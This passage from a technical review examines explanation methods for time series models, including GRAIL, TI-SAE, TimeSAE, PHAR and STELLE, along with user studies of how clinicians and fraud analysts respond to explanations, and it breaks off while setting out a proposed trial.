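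Over 40 heartbeats, age had an average absolute score of 1.663, compared with 1.430 for the QRS complex, 0.452 for the T wave and 0.238 for sex. The scores are in log-odds, so a score of 1.663 multiplies or divides the odds of the diagnosis by about 5.3. Age was the most important part for 62.5% of the heartbeats.

In a direct check, replacing only the patient's age with the group's median changed the log-odds by 1.149 on average, close to age's average signed score of 1.265. On artificial data with three fixed inputs, GRAIL also gave clearly positive average scores to the two useful inputs and a score near zero to the irrelevant one.

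An importance map of the heartbeat alone could not have shown that the model relies on age. The QRS complex scored highest in 57.5% of heartbeats when the researchers scored only the recording, but in 32.5% when they added age and sex as parts. This reliance on age gives a developer good reason to test the model separately on older and younger patients. It doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the normal range for a heart recording varies with age.

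### Do meaningful boundaries make scores more faithful?

Named regions are easier to discuss than arbitrary windows, but they don't necessarily give more faithful scores. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* compared eight ways of cutting a recording into segments, using five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than where the cuts fell, and segments of equal length did better than most of the more sophisticated methods.

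Huang and colleagues found the opposite on two datasets, where replacing ShapeX's segments with equal ones made its explanations worse. On the ECG data, GRAIL's on-manifold score was also much higher when cardiologists marked the boundaries (0.828) than when GRAIL found them itself (0.496). Part of this gap may come from the generator, which fitted the data much worse when the boundaries were in the wrong places.

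All eight methods in the segmentation study placed boundaries by algorithm, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from boundaries chosen by experts. But the argument for named regions is currently based more on readability than on faithfulness. It is also unknown whether named regions help readers. Jutte and colleagues and Menadjiev and colleagues both say they still need to test their explanations with users.

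### Amounts, thresholds and baselines

Scores for named parts show some of what a saliency map omits. A single score for "fall" describes a shape that the reader would otherwise have to piece together from six hourly scores, and its sign distinguishes a fall from a rise. There are usually fewer numbers to read, but there can still be many. GRAIL, for example, spread a heartbeat's importance over the equivalent of about 46 parts before adding them up into regions.

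Scores for named parts of the signal still don't include a threshold. The fall scores 80 whether the alarm sounds above an index of 50 or 75, so a nurse can't tell from the score that the limit is a fall of 10 mmHg. For the abnormal heartbeat, GRAIL's output showed how far the QRS complex's level was from normal, but not how much closer to normal it would have to be for the model's prediction to change.

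With the amount printed beside the score, a nurse could work out that a fall 6 mmHg smaller would lower the index to 50. As with scores for single hours, this works only because the alarm is a simple formula.

The scores for this alarm also still depend on the baseline's fall, though no longer on its level. If the reference group is a ward where pressure typically falls by 4 mmHg, this patient's fall scores 60 instead of 80. If pressure there typically falls by 20 mmHg, the same fall scores −20, even though the alarm is sounding.

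Faithfulness tests may not help to choose between reference groups. Menadjiev and colleagues tried five kinds of reference for GRAIL, including all patients, normal recordings and recordings of the class the model predicted. On the ECG data with expert boundaries, the on-manifold faithfulness scores ranged only from 0.669 to 0.696. The researchers conclude that the choice of reference determines what an importance score means. For example, it could mean distance from a normal heartbeat or from a typical case of the disease. A cardiologist therefore needs to know the reference group before interpreting the importance scores.

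## Explaining with learned concepts, rules and plain-language statements

Instead of scoring parts of a recording, an explanation can state the pattern or rule behind the output. The blood pressure alarm has a short one:

The alarm sounds if the three-hour mean falls by more than 10 mmHg.

The rule applies to every patient and includes the limit, which scores for single hours and for named parts leave out. To write such a rule for a neural network, a method has to find the patterns, put them into words and check that the network uses them.

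### A dictionary of patterns shared between patients

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers have used such networks to look for recognisable patterns inside language models. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* applies the idea to networks that use 48 hours of intensive care records to predict death, a long stay or readmission. The method, TI-SAE, leaves the hospital network unchanged and works in five steps:

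1. Run the network on a patient's record and collect its internal activity, a list of numbers for each observation. Arrange the lists in a grid of hours and variables.
2. Learn 1,280 dictionary entries that can rebuild this activity for all patients. Each entry uses only three variables to do so, and a penalty encourages them to come from the same organ system.
3. For each patient, find up to four time windows in which an entry is active.
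4. Train a small selector to pick the windows behind the prediction. The selected windows should reproduce the network's output by themselves, and removing them should weaken it.
5. Show a language model each common entry's variables, its association with death and up to 20 example records, and ask for a short label.

A window has the shape of a bell curve:

openness at hour t = exp(−(t − μ)² / (2σ²))

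Here μ is the window's centre and σ its width. A window centred on hour 24 with a width of 3 is fully open at hour 24 and 61% open at hours 21 and 27. Leaving out constant terms, the dictionary rebuilds the network's activity for variable v at hour t as

Σ (strength of entry k at hour t) × (weight of v in entry k) × (activity pattern of entry k)

The sum runs over all entries. The weights and activity patterns are the same for every patient, while the strengths and windows differ.

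This lets doctors compare patients. For one patient predicted to die, the main entries included "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output) around hour 33 and "Coma with Mechanical Ventilation" around hour 46. If another patient's explanation contained the same kidney entry around hour 10, a doctor would know that the network had responded to the same pattern 23 hours earlier than in the first patient. TimeSHAP and Dynamask produce a separate map for each patient, so the doctor would have to judge whether two highlighted areas show the same pattern.

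The comparison works only within one network and one dictionary. When the researchers retrained the dictionary and selector with different random starting values, 77% of matched entries still shared at least two of their three variables, compared with 1.2% by chance. Agreement about which entries mattered was much lower, at 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random matching gives 0.07. Between different hospital networks, this agreement was 0.09 to 0.16. Two hospitals that each train their own dictionary therefore can't assume their explanations correspond.

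### How faithful TI-SAE is

The researchers tested faithfulness on five networks by replacing the observations that each method ranked highest and averaging the change in the prediction. A higher average means a more faithful method. In their main test, they replaced an observation with the nearest value of the same variable in the same patient's record. They also tried the variable's median across patients.

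| Network | Nearest value: TI-SAE | Nearest value: integrated gradients | Nearest value: TimeSHAP | Nearest value: random | Median: TI-SAE | Median: integrated gradients | Median: TimeSHAP | Median: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.058 | 0.022 |
| Pretrained transformer | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.014 |
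| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.106 | 0.087 | 0.025 |

With nearest values, TI-SAE beat all competing methods on the first four networks, and TimeSHAP was close to random on several of them. With medians, TI-SAE came first on only one network, by 0.001, and TimeSHAP did clearly better than random on all five. In a third test, which deleted the observations entirely, TI-SAE came first on two networks.

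As in earlier comparisons, part of the difference may arise because the test resembles the method, since integrated gradients also used the median as its baseline here. The nearest-value test is arguably more realistic because it fills gaps with readings from the same patient. But it can leave a long decline almost intact, because the nearest reading is often nearly the same as the one it replaces.

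TI-SAE did badly on STraTS because each STraTS layer averages its output with its input, which gradually blurs the differences between observations that the dictionary needs. When the researchers replaced the averaging step and retrained the network, TI-SAE's score for predicting deaths in MIMIC-III rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the 0.048 for integrated gradients. A hospital that already uses such a network would have to change the model to explain it this way.

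Making the entries readable also lowered TI-SAE's score. For deaths in MIMIC-III, it scored 0.149 on the first transformer, compared with 0.184 without the penalty that keeps entries within one organ system. Removing that penalty reduced the share of entries with at least two variables from the same system from 92% to 37%, and one entry combined a kidney marker, the patient's eye-opening response and insulin. The network may use mixtures like this, in which case a dictionary that keeps organ systems apart describes it less accurately. Removing the time windows hardly changed the score, at 0.145, but the explanation could no longer show when a pattern was active.

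### Are the labels right?

Four clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of the labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). The four clinicians' average ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40. No label received a 1, but six received a 2 from at least one clinician. The clinicians often objected to labels that named a cause the variables couldn't establish. For example, one entry was labeled "cardiogenic shock", which means that the heart is failing to pump enough blood, but its variables didn't distinguish this from other types of shock.

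The clinicians saw the same variables and example records as the language model. Their ratings therefore measure a label's plausibility, or how well it fits those examples, but a label can fit all of them and still describe the network incorrectly.

Suppose a dictionary for the blood pressure alarm has an entry that responds to a fall in pressure. The ten records with the strongest response would all have large falls, and most would probably end with low readings. A language model could reasonably label the entry "low blood pressure", and clinicians who saw the same ten records could agree. The entry would be inactive for a patient whose pressure stayed at 60, which would show that the label is wrong, but the ten records would not include such a patient.

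Some entries are also hard to check against the record. One labelled "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability" (steady blood pressure) gives some weight to NT-proBNP, a marker of heart failure that nobody had measured in any of its example patients. The researchers suggest that the network may infer something about the marker from other variables, but this can't be confirmed from the record.

Each entry also has an odds ratio, which compares the odds of death when the entry is active with the odds when it is not. The ratio is 4.85 for an entry about ventilated patients with respiratory failure and 0.16 for one about ventilated patients with adequate oxygen. These ratios describe which patients died, so a doctor can't conclude from them what would happen if a patient's ventilation changed.

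### Turning concepts into sentences

The researchers also tested whether the dictionary improves written explanations. For each of 50 patients, a language model with the patient's full record wrote two explanations of up to 150 words each. One used TI-SAE's top five concepts with their labels, and the other used the 75 cells that integrated gradients ranked highest. The four clinicians compared the two texts, and the table shows their majority votes.

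| Question | TI-SAE preferred | Integrated gradients preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which text better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Which is more useful for deciding on next steps? | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Which is more faithful to the analysis it came from? | 4 | 4 | 42 |

TI-SAE did better on usefulness, but it won fewer than half of the comparisons. One clinician preferred each method 22 times. The clinicians agreed on individual patients only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The last question was about whether the text matched the list of concepts or cells, so it didn't test whether that list matched the network.

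A further experiment suggests that the advantage came largely from the labels. The researchers asked another language model to judge which text better identified clinical concepts. TI-SAE originally won 33 to 15, with two ties. Without the labels and their descriptions, the result was 24 to 23, with three ties. The judge also rated TI-SAE's unlabelled concepts as less actionable than individual cells. When the researchers restored only a summary of how common each concept was, when it usually occurred and how it related to death, TI-SAE won 31 to 19.

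In the most informative comparison, the competing method, integrated gradients, received the same kind of help. A language model first grouped the cells it highlighted into concepts for each patient, then wrote the explanation. Integrated gradients won 39 to 11, so readers who only want fluent clinical prose may not need a dictionary.

The researchers reply that their labels draw on evidence from many patients, and that collecting this evidence requires a shared dictionary. This is a good reason to use a shared dictionary when comparing patients, since a concept invented separately for each patient has no fixed meaning. But it doesn't show that the labelled text describes the network more accurately.

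*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* warns that a language model with strong medical knowledge "can produce fluent explanations from any source", and its own examples show this. The language model explained one patient's predicted 64.6% risk of death twice, once from the network's attention scores and once from TI-SAE, the paper's method. Both explanations describe a cold patient on a ventilator, with impaired consciousness, low urine output and a probable heart rhythm problem. They also both mention hypothermia, though every temperature they cite is above 35 °C, the usual clinical threshold for hypothermia.

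Either text could be mistaken for a doctor's note. Because the language model had the full record, a reader can't tell which sentences reflect the hospital network and which reflect the language model's own interpretation of the patient's record. Neither text states how much any change would lower the predicted risk.

### Changing a concept and running the model again

Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, use a sparse autoencoder in a way that can show what a change would do to the output. Their method learns concepts from the recordings themselves and needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for a commercial forecasting model whose internal activity is hidden. An encoder turns a recording into a few active concepts, and a decoder turns the concepts back into a recording. Training minimises

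‖x − x̃‖² + η × (number of active concepts) + ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² + two further terms

Here x is the real recording, x̃ the rebuilt one and f the model. The first term keeps the rebuilt recording close to the original, the second keeps the explanation short, and the third keeps the model's output the same. Of the remaining two terms, one trains the encoder to recognise new combinations of concepts, and the other encourages changes to a given concept to affect the output consistently.

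To measure a concept's effect, the analyst changes its strength, rebuilds the recording and runs the model:

effect = average output after the change − average output before it

Suppose a dictionary for the blood pressure alarm has a concept for the patient's decline, with strength 1. Halving the strength gives readings of 80, 80, 80, 74, 72 and 70. The index falls from 80 to 40, so the alarm does not sound. By trying other strengths, the analyst would find that the alarm stops at 0.625, which corresponds to a fall of 10 mmHg. Like a counterfactual search, this method finds a change that alters the output, but it changes one pattern rather than scattered cells.

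The learned concepts have no names, so to connect them to familiar terms, an analyst supplies recordings that contain a known pattern, and a classifier learns which concept activity accompanies it. Oublal and colleagues also collected movement recordings of long jumpers, in which experts marked the run-up, take-off, flight and landing and judged their quality. A coach with a model of jumping performance could use such labels to find concepts related to a bad take-off, then test how the predicted performance changes when those concepts are removed, though the result would apply only to the model and not to the athlete.

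Oublal and colleagues prove that the method ranks two concepts' effects correctly if the model's outputs for the altered recordings are close enough to its outputs for the true change. This condition is hard to verify because nobody can observe what the recording would have been if only that concept had differed.

The experiments measured the squared change in the model's output when the relevant concepts were switched off. TimeSAE scored highest on three of five datasets, and CounTS, the counterfactual method that separates changeable factors from fixed ones, scored highest on the other two. On heart recordings the scores were 1.78 for TimeSAE, 1.86 for CounTS and 0.92 for integrated gradients. The test removes components of a learned representation, so it suits TimeSAE better than it suits methods that score cells.

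Removing the third term from the training objective lowered the faithfulness score the most, from 2.12 to 1.31. Removing the counterfactual term lowered it only to 1.91.

Oublal and colleagues also report that TimeSAE loses much less quality than earlier methods on unfamiliar data, but this depends on the measure. On electricity data from a different source, its faithfulness score fell only from 2.12 to 2.09, but its agreement with the cells known to be important fell from 0.741 to 0.641. TimeX++ fell slightly less on that agreement measure, from 0.719 to 0.628.

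### Rules built from importance scores

Rules can state values and times directly. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, build them from ordinary importance scores, such as those from SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's Shapley method) or LIME. One of their illustrations is:

If temperature at timestep 10 is above 50 and pressure at timestep 11 is below 10, then the class is failure (confidence 0.85).

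An engineer could check this rule against the machine's log, compare the limits with the manufacturer's specifications, or search for other runs that satisfy it. PHAR produces such a rule in four steps:

1. Score every cell and keep those with the largest scores, for example the top 10%.
2. Change the selected cells together by random amounts and run the model on each altered recording.
3. For each cell, find an interval of values that preserves the model's original class.
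4. Join the intervals with "and", then measure the rule's coverage and confidence on test recordings.

Coverage is the share of test recordings that satisfy the rule. Confidence is the share of those recordings that the model puts in the stated class. If 20 of 200 recordings satisfy the rule above and the model predicts failure for 17 of them, coverage is 10% and confidence is 85%.

The alarm shows how such a rule can mislead. Suppose the scores select hours 4, 5 and 6, and PHAR varies each reading by up to 5 mmHg. The alarm sounds every time, so the rule is:

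If hour 4 is between 63 and 73, hour 5 between 59 and 69, and hour 6 between 55 and 65, the alarm sounds.

This is correct as long as the first three readings stay at 80. But a patient whose pressure is 64 at all six hours satisfies the rule even though the alarm doesn't sound, and the alarm does sound for the patient whose pressure fell from 120 to 100, who doesn't satisfy the rule. Each PHAR condition concerns one cell, so the conditions can't directly express a difference between two periods. Low confidence on test recordings could reveal the problem, but only if enough of the recordings came from patients with steady low pressure.

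The limits are also easy to misread. PHAR's intervals contain values that keep the class the same, and the class may stay the same well beyond them. With the other readings unchanged, hour 4 would have to reach 86 to stop the alarm, but a nurse might think that raising it above 73 would be enough.

Several different rules can fit the same prediction because neighbouring readings carry similar information. For example, SHAP might lead to a rule about hour 4 and LIME to one about hour 6. PHAR can keep only the conditions that all rules share, combine every condition, or choose the rule with the highest confidence, among other options. This gives a single clear rule, but PHAR selects it using measures such as coverage and confidence, which don't establish which reading the model used.

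Mozolewski and colleagues tested PHAR on public time series datasets and found that its rules were about as good as those from Anchor, an established method that searches for rules directly. PHAR also explained more recordings and worked better on long series. They chose PHAR's settings by how well its rules did on test recordings. If they used the same recordings for the final measurements, confidence and coverage could be lower on new data than reported. These measures also don't show whether an expert would understand the rules.

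### Rules about time

Many patterns that experts care about don't happen at a fixed timestep. Signal temporal logic, a formal language that engineers use to specify how machines should behave, has operators for describing such patterns. "Eventually" means that a condition holds at some point in a time interval, "globally" means that it holds throughout the interval, and "until" means that one condition holds until another becomes true. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a room whose temperature reaches 25 degrees within 10 minutes and then stays above 22 degrees for an hour.

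A formula's robustness is the margin by which a recording satisfies or violates it. For a simple limit, this is the distance from the limit. For "eventually", it is the largest margin in the interval, and for "globally", it is the smallest.

Suppose the alarm updates every hour and the patient's pressure stays at 60 mmHg after hour 6. The falls in the three-hour mean at hours 6 to 9 are 16, 14.7, 10.7 and 4 mmHg. The formula "the fall eventually exceeds 10 between hours 6 and 9" depends on the largest fall, so its robustness is 16 − 10 = 6 mmHg. "The fall exceeds 10 throughout hours 6 to 9" depends on the smallest fall, so its robustness is 4 − 10 = −6 mmHg, and the negative value means the formula is false. The threshold and the robustness are both in mmHg, a unit nurses already use.

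This works because the formula refers to the fall in pressure. A method can select only from the concepts available to it. If the library contained only formulas that set limits on the pressure itself, one could describe this patient's last three hours as "below 70 throughout", but that is also true of a patient with a steady pressure of 64.

Ferfoglia and colleagues use temporal logic in a classifier called STELLE. STELLE makes the predictions itself, so it can replace a black box but can't explain an existing one. It first generates a varied library of short formulas at random. It then measures how closely each recording matches each formula and how unusual the recording's robustness is compared with other classes. A neural network predicts the class from these numbers.

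To explain a prediction, STELLE applies integrated gradients to the formulas, selects the most relevant ones and simplifies them. It therefore still uses importance scores, but it ranks statements, each with a time interval and a limit, instead of single cells.

In one test, STELLE classified four-channel recordings of hand movements. One of its explanations was that channel 1 reaches at least 2.156 at some point between timesteps 30 and 40. An engineer could run this formula on every new recording and see how narrowly each one satisfies it. Someone trying to understand the movement would still have to find out what channel 1 measures and why 2.156 matters.

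The explanations for a whole class can be much harder to read. For an epilepsy dataset, they contained about 102 symbols on average after simplification, compared with about nine for a single correct prediction. One explanation for a class of hand movements had three alternatives, but the second was the first with an extra condition, so it covered no additional recordings.

STELLE was also less accurate than most competing methods. Over ten datasets, it classified 64% of recordings correctly on average, while one competitor reached 79%. A 15-percentage-point gap would matter in a hospital or factory, though Ferfoglia and colleagues describe STELLE's loss of accuracy as not substantial. The gap varied widely between datasets. On the epilepsy dataset, STELLE reached 94% and its competitors averaged 97%.

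A classifier built from formulas can still produce unfaithful explanations. After selecting a formula, STELLE may negate it or adjust the formula's limit to separate the classes better, so the reader may see a different formula from the one the network used. STELLE also builds its explanations for whole classes from the true labels of the training recordings rather than its own predictions. These explanations therefore describe the classes in the data and could fail to show a mistake that the network makes consistently.

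### Checking a readable explanation

Readers can test a rule by looking for recordings that satisfy it but get a different output, and recordings that break it but get the same output. The patient with a steady pressure of 64 and the patient whose pressure fell from 120 to 100 are the two exceptions to the PHAR rule above. It helps to construct such cases, because the test data may not contain them.

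The equivalent for a concept is to remove it and run the model. In the TI-SAE study, removing the 26 concepts that the selector ranked highest changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for removing 26 of the selected concepts in random order. This supports the ranking, but not the labels. To test a label, an analyst could collect recordings that clearly fit it and check whether the concept is active in them.

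Patterns missing from the dictionary are harder to find. TI-SAE rebuilt the five networks' internal activity with a similarity of 0.83 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Whatever it failed to rebuild can't appear in an explanation, even if the network relies on it. A developer can at least run the rest of the network on the rebuilt activity and see how much its predictions change.

A clear explanation is not evidence that the prediction is right. Ferfoglia and colleagues measured the separability of STELLE's formulas for single predictions on three datasets. Separability is the share of recordings from other classes that a formula excludes. Every formula scored 100%, including those given for wrong predictions. On two of the datasets, the formulas for wrong predictions were hardly longer than those for correct ones, averaging 4.7 symbols versus 3.8 for hand movements and 9.7 versus 9.2 for epilepsy.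 A reader who saw one of these formulas would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

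## What happens when people use these explanations

An explanation can be faithful and clear without helping the people who use it. User studies have measured whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict what the model will do after seeing it, and whether they make better decisions. An explanation that does well on one of these measures may not do well on the others, and most evidence on time series models covers only whether people like the explanation.

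### Which explanations people like

*How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) asked people without technical training to compare explanations of a network that sorts heartbeats from real heart recordings into five types. Each question showed a heartbeat, the network's label and two explanations, and the participant picked the better explanation. Three of the four explanation methods highlighted parts of the curve, and the fourth showed heartbeats from the training data that produced similar activity inside the network.

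People chose the similar heartbeats in 84.8% of the comparisons that included them. The figures for the highlighting methods were 42.0% for Grad-CAM++, 40.4% for gradient saliency maps and 32.8% for SHAP. In total, 455 people took part in four separate experiments, on images, text, sound and heartbeats.

Jeyakumar and colleagues observe that the highlights sometimes fell on flat stretches of the recording rather than on the heartbeat's spikes, which may have put people off. But if the network relied on a flat stretch, that highlight revealed something important. A similar heartbeat can look convincing without showing what the network responded to. A nurse shown another patient with the same fall in blood pressure wouldn't know whether the alarm had responded to the fall or to the low readings at the end.

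Clinicians with little time had different preferences. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive care clinicians imagined a tool that predicts cardiac arrest from time series of vital signs and updates every few minutes, but nobody used a working model. The emergency scenario used only information from a patient's arrival.

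The clinicians wanted to know which variables a prediction was based on and, in intensive care, what change in the patient had led to it. They considered explanations that used similar patients or counterfactuals unusable when they had very little time to act. A saliency map for the blood pressure alarm would meet only the first request, while "pressure fell by 16 mmHg" would meet both. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that an important variable, such as age, isn't worth highlighting if patients of every age would get the same follow-up.

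In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP plots, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. They also asked for normal ranges, thresholds and a more dynamic view of time series, which importance scores alone don't provide.

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a survey of 12 cardiologists who read heartbeat reports combining SHAP scores with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey didn't test whether they trusted the model more when it was right than when it was wrong.

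Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted explanations that matched how they already thought about a patient. One doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". This preference for plausibility would favour an unfaithful explanation whenever the model's reasoning is unusual. Some clinicians also valued plausible explanations that challenged their view. Like these interviews, the clinicians' ratings of TI-SAE's labels and texts are evidence of what experts like, not of how they decide.

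### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by showing them new cases and asking what it will do. Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, ran this kind of test with share price forecasts. Their method explains a forecasting model as a whole by showing a few well-chosen forecasts next to what happened.

To choose the examples, INSIGHTS scores every short segment of data in up to three ways: how steep its trend is, how far it goes outside the normal range, and how sharply its direction changes. It then adds segments to the set one at a time, each time picking the one least like those already in the set from a handful of high-scoring candidates. It measures similarity with dynamic time warping, which compares two curves after stretching them in time to line up their shapes.

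For the blood pressure alarm, a varied set might include a patient whose pressure stays at 60, which doesn't set off the alarm, and the patient whose pressure fell from 120 to 100, which does. A nurse could work out from these two cases that the alarm responds to a fall, but she would need cases close to the limit to learn how large the fall must be.

In the user study, 103 participants, recruited mainly from science and engineering programmes, each saw six example forecasts. They then picked the model's forecast from three options for each of four price histories. Those who saw examples chosen by INSIGHTS were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw examples chosen by ProtoDash, an older method for selecting representative cases. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

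The difference between the groups was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.08), so the paper's claim of "enhanced understanding" is stronger than its evidence. The model was also very simple, repeating the previous price with some random noise. Both groups saw examples, so the study can't show whether examples work better than saliency maps. It's also unclear how much the examples helped, because every group saw an explanation and some participants might have guessed the right option from the price history alone.

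Eini Porat and colleagues also interviewed three intensive care clinicians about a model that forecasts heart rate. One noticed from the examples they were shown that the model relied heavily on the latest three readings, which matched how the researchers had set it up. But the clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever examples they saw, including randomly chosen ones. They also said they would need something like a heatmap or feature importance to understand a particular prediction.

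### Fraud analysts' decisions

Few people have to predict a model's output as part of their job. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, cite earlier research in which success at this task didn't show how well explanations would help people with a real one. They therefore measured decisions, building on an experiment by Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*

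In the 2021 experiment, three professional fraud analysts approved or declined online purchases that a retailer's model was unsure about. The data were tables of facts about each purchase and its history, not time series. The analysts worked first from these facts alone, then with the model's risk score added, and finally with both the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six inputs with the largest importance scores, in red if they raised the risk score and green if they lowered it.

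The analysts' accuracy was 62% with the facts alone, 51% with the risk score, and between 57% and 60% with the three explanation methods. The explanations seemed to reverse part of the drop in accuracy caused by the risk score, but their improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had also chosen the purchases so that half were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see.

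Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same three analysts and gave them purchases they hadn't seen before, with the real fraud rate of 15%. The analysts could now also pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases. Two of the conditions were placebos with fake explanations, one listing randomly chosen inputs and the other irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

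The main measure was the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counted as a $300 loss, because it can lead to more fraud and to penalties from card companies. Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase counted as an $80 loss. The times in the table include ten minutes for each purchase that went to a senior colleague.

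| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| The same, with SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| The same, with random inputs | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
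| The same, with irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score made the analysts much faster. None of the explanations significantly changed the losses compared with the score alone, and the fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts down.

Accuracy would have been a misleading measure here. Decisions made with LIME were the most accurate but also led to the largest losses, because accuracy doesn't account for the value of each purchase and counts both kinds of error equally. The analysts were also most confident with LIME, saying they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the risk score alone. When they saw fake explanations, they rated the information as much worse, but their decisions hardly changed.

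With only three analysts, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the fake ones last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations during the experiment.

### Doctors choosing doses

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors saw each patient's measurements over time in a graph and a table. In some cases they saw nothing else. In others they also saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, an AI system's recommended doses, or the AI's recommendation with an explanation.

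The patient data were time series, but the explanation wasn't about time. The AI system sorts patients into 750 types and recommends doses for each type. The explanation listed the five variables for which the patient was closest to the average for their type. This helps explain why the system assigned the patient to that type, but not why patients of that type should get the recommended dose.

The AI recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour from what doctors chose without it, and by 85 ml per hour when it came with an explanation. For the blood pressure drug, the shift was the same with or without the explanation. The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the recommendations.

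Nagendran and colleagues measured influence on doctors' decisions rather than benefit, because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients. Their measure would have counted a move towards a harmful recommendation the same as a move towards a good one. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation that included unsafe recommendations, in which doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's advice. To know whether such changes help patients, researchers have to count separately how often doctors accept safe advice and how often they reject unsafe advice.

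A study of insulin doses comes closer to testing whether explanations of time series improve decisions. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave eight clinicians the records of 40 patients with type 2 diabetes, including several days of glucose readings and insulin doses. A network recommended the next dose. The explanation still consisted of importance scores, but it scored items that a diabetes specialist would name, such as glucose after yesterday's lunch, and pairs of items that acted together.

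The table shows the average results. The error is the difference, in units of insulin, from the dose chosen by a panel of three experts.

| What the clinicians saw | Average error | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's records | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Records and recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Records, recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but the part due to the explanation, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not. Practice may also have contributed, because the clinicians saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, and always in this order. Accuracy improved significantly only among the less experienced clinicians, while confidence rose in both groups.

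Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment for not separating the effect of a model from the effect of its explanations. Five anaesthetists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither, but nobody used the model without explanations.

He and colleagues also tested faulty explanations on ten cases by shuffling the scores among the items. The benefit, a combined measure of accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became negative. Less experienced clinicians were especially vulnerable. Unlike the fraud analysts, these clinicians seem to have been influenced by the content of the explanations.

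A further concern is that the researchers built the correct explanations by adding penalties that push the scores towards medical knowledge. For one patient, the pre-lunch insulin dose had gone down and glucose after lunch had gone up, which should be a reason to give more insulin. According to the original explanation, this combination had lowered the recommended dose, but according to the revised one, it had raised it.

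The original and revised explanations described the same network. If that network did respond in the wrong direction, the revised explanation would hide a fault the clinician needed to know about. Experts judged 74.3% of the revised items fully correct, compared with 52.5% of the original ones, but they were checking the items against medical knowledge, not against the network.

### What remains untested

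None of these studies assigned saliency maps and domain-level explanations of the same time series model to different cases and measured the resulting decisions, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Jeyakumar and colleagues compared highlighted curves with examples but measured only preference, and GRAIL has not had a user study. In their 2026 survey, Schlegel and Seidl compare counterfactual methods on computed criteria, such as how many readings they change, and leave better user-centred design to future research. Chukwu and colleagues find that the usual evaluation measures leave out the user.

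It's therefore unknown whether explanations in domain terms improve decisions. The disappointing results for fraud and sepsis came from explanations that only listed a few variables, without thresholds or target values. Those results are stronger evidence against such lists than against a statement like "pressure fell by 16 mmHg; the alarm sounds above a fall of 10".

### A trial that would test it

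Suppose a hospital has a network that warns when a patient may be deteriorating. Clinicians look at recordings from past patients and decide which patients need an urgent visit. A panel of experts has already judged each case without seeing the network's output. The trial uses one network and one set of cases, with six conditions:

- the recording alone
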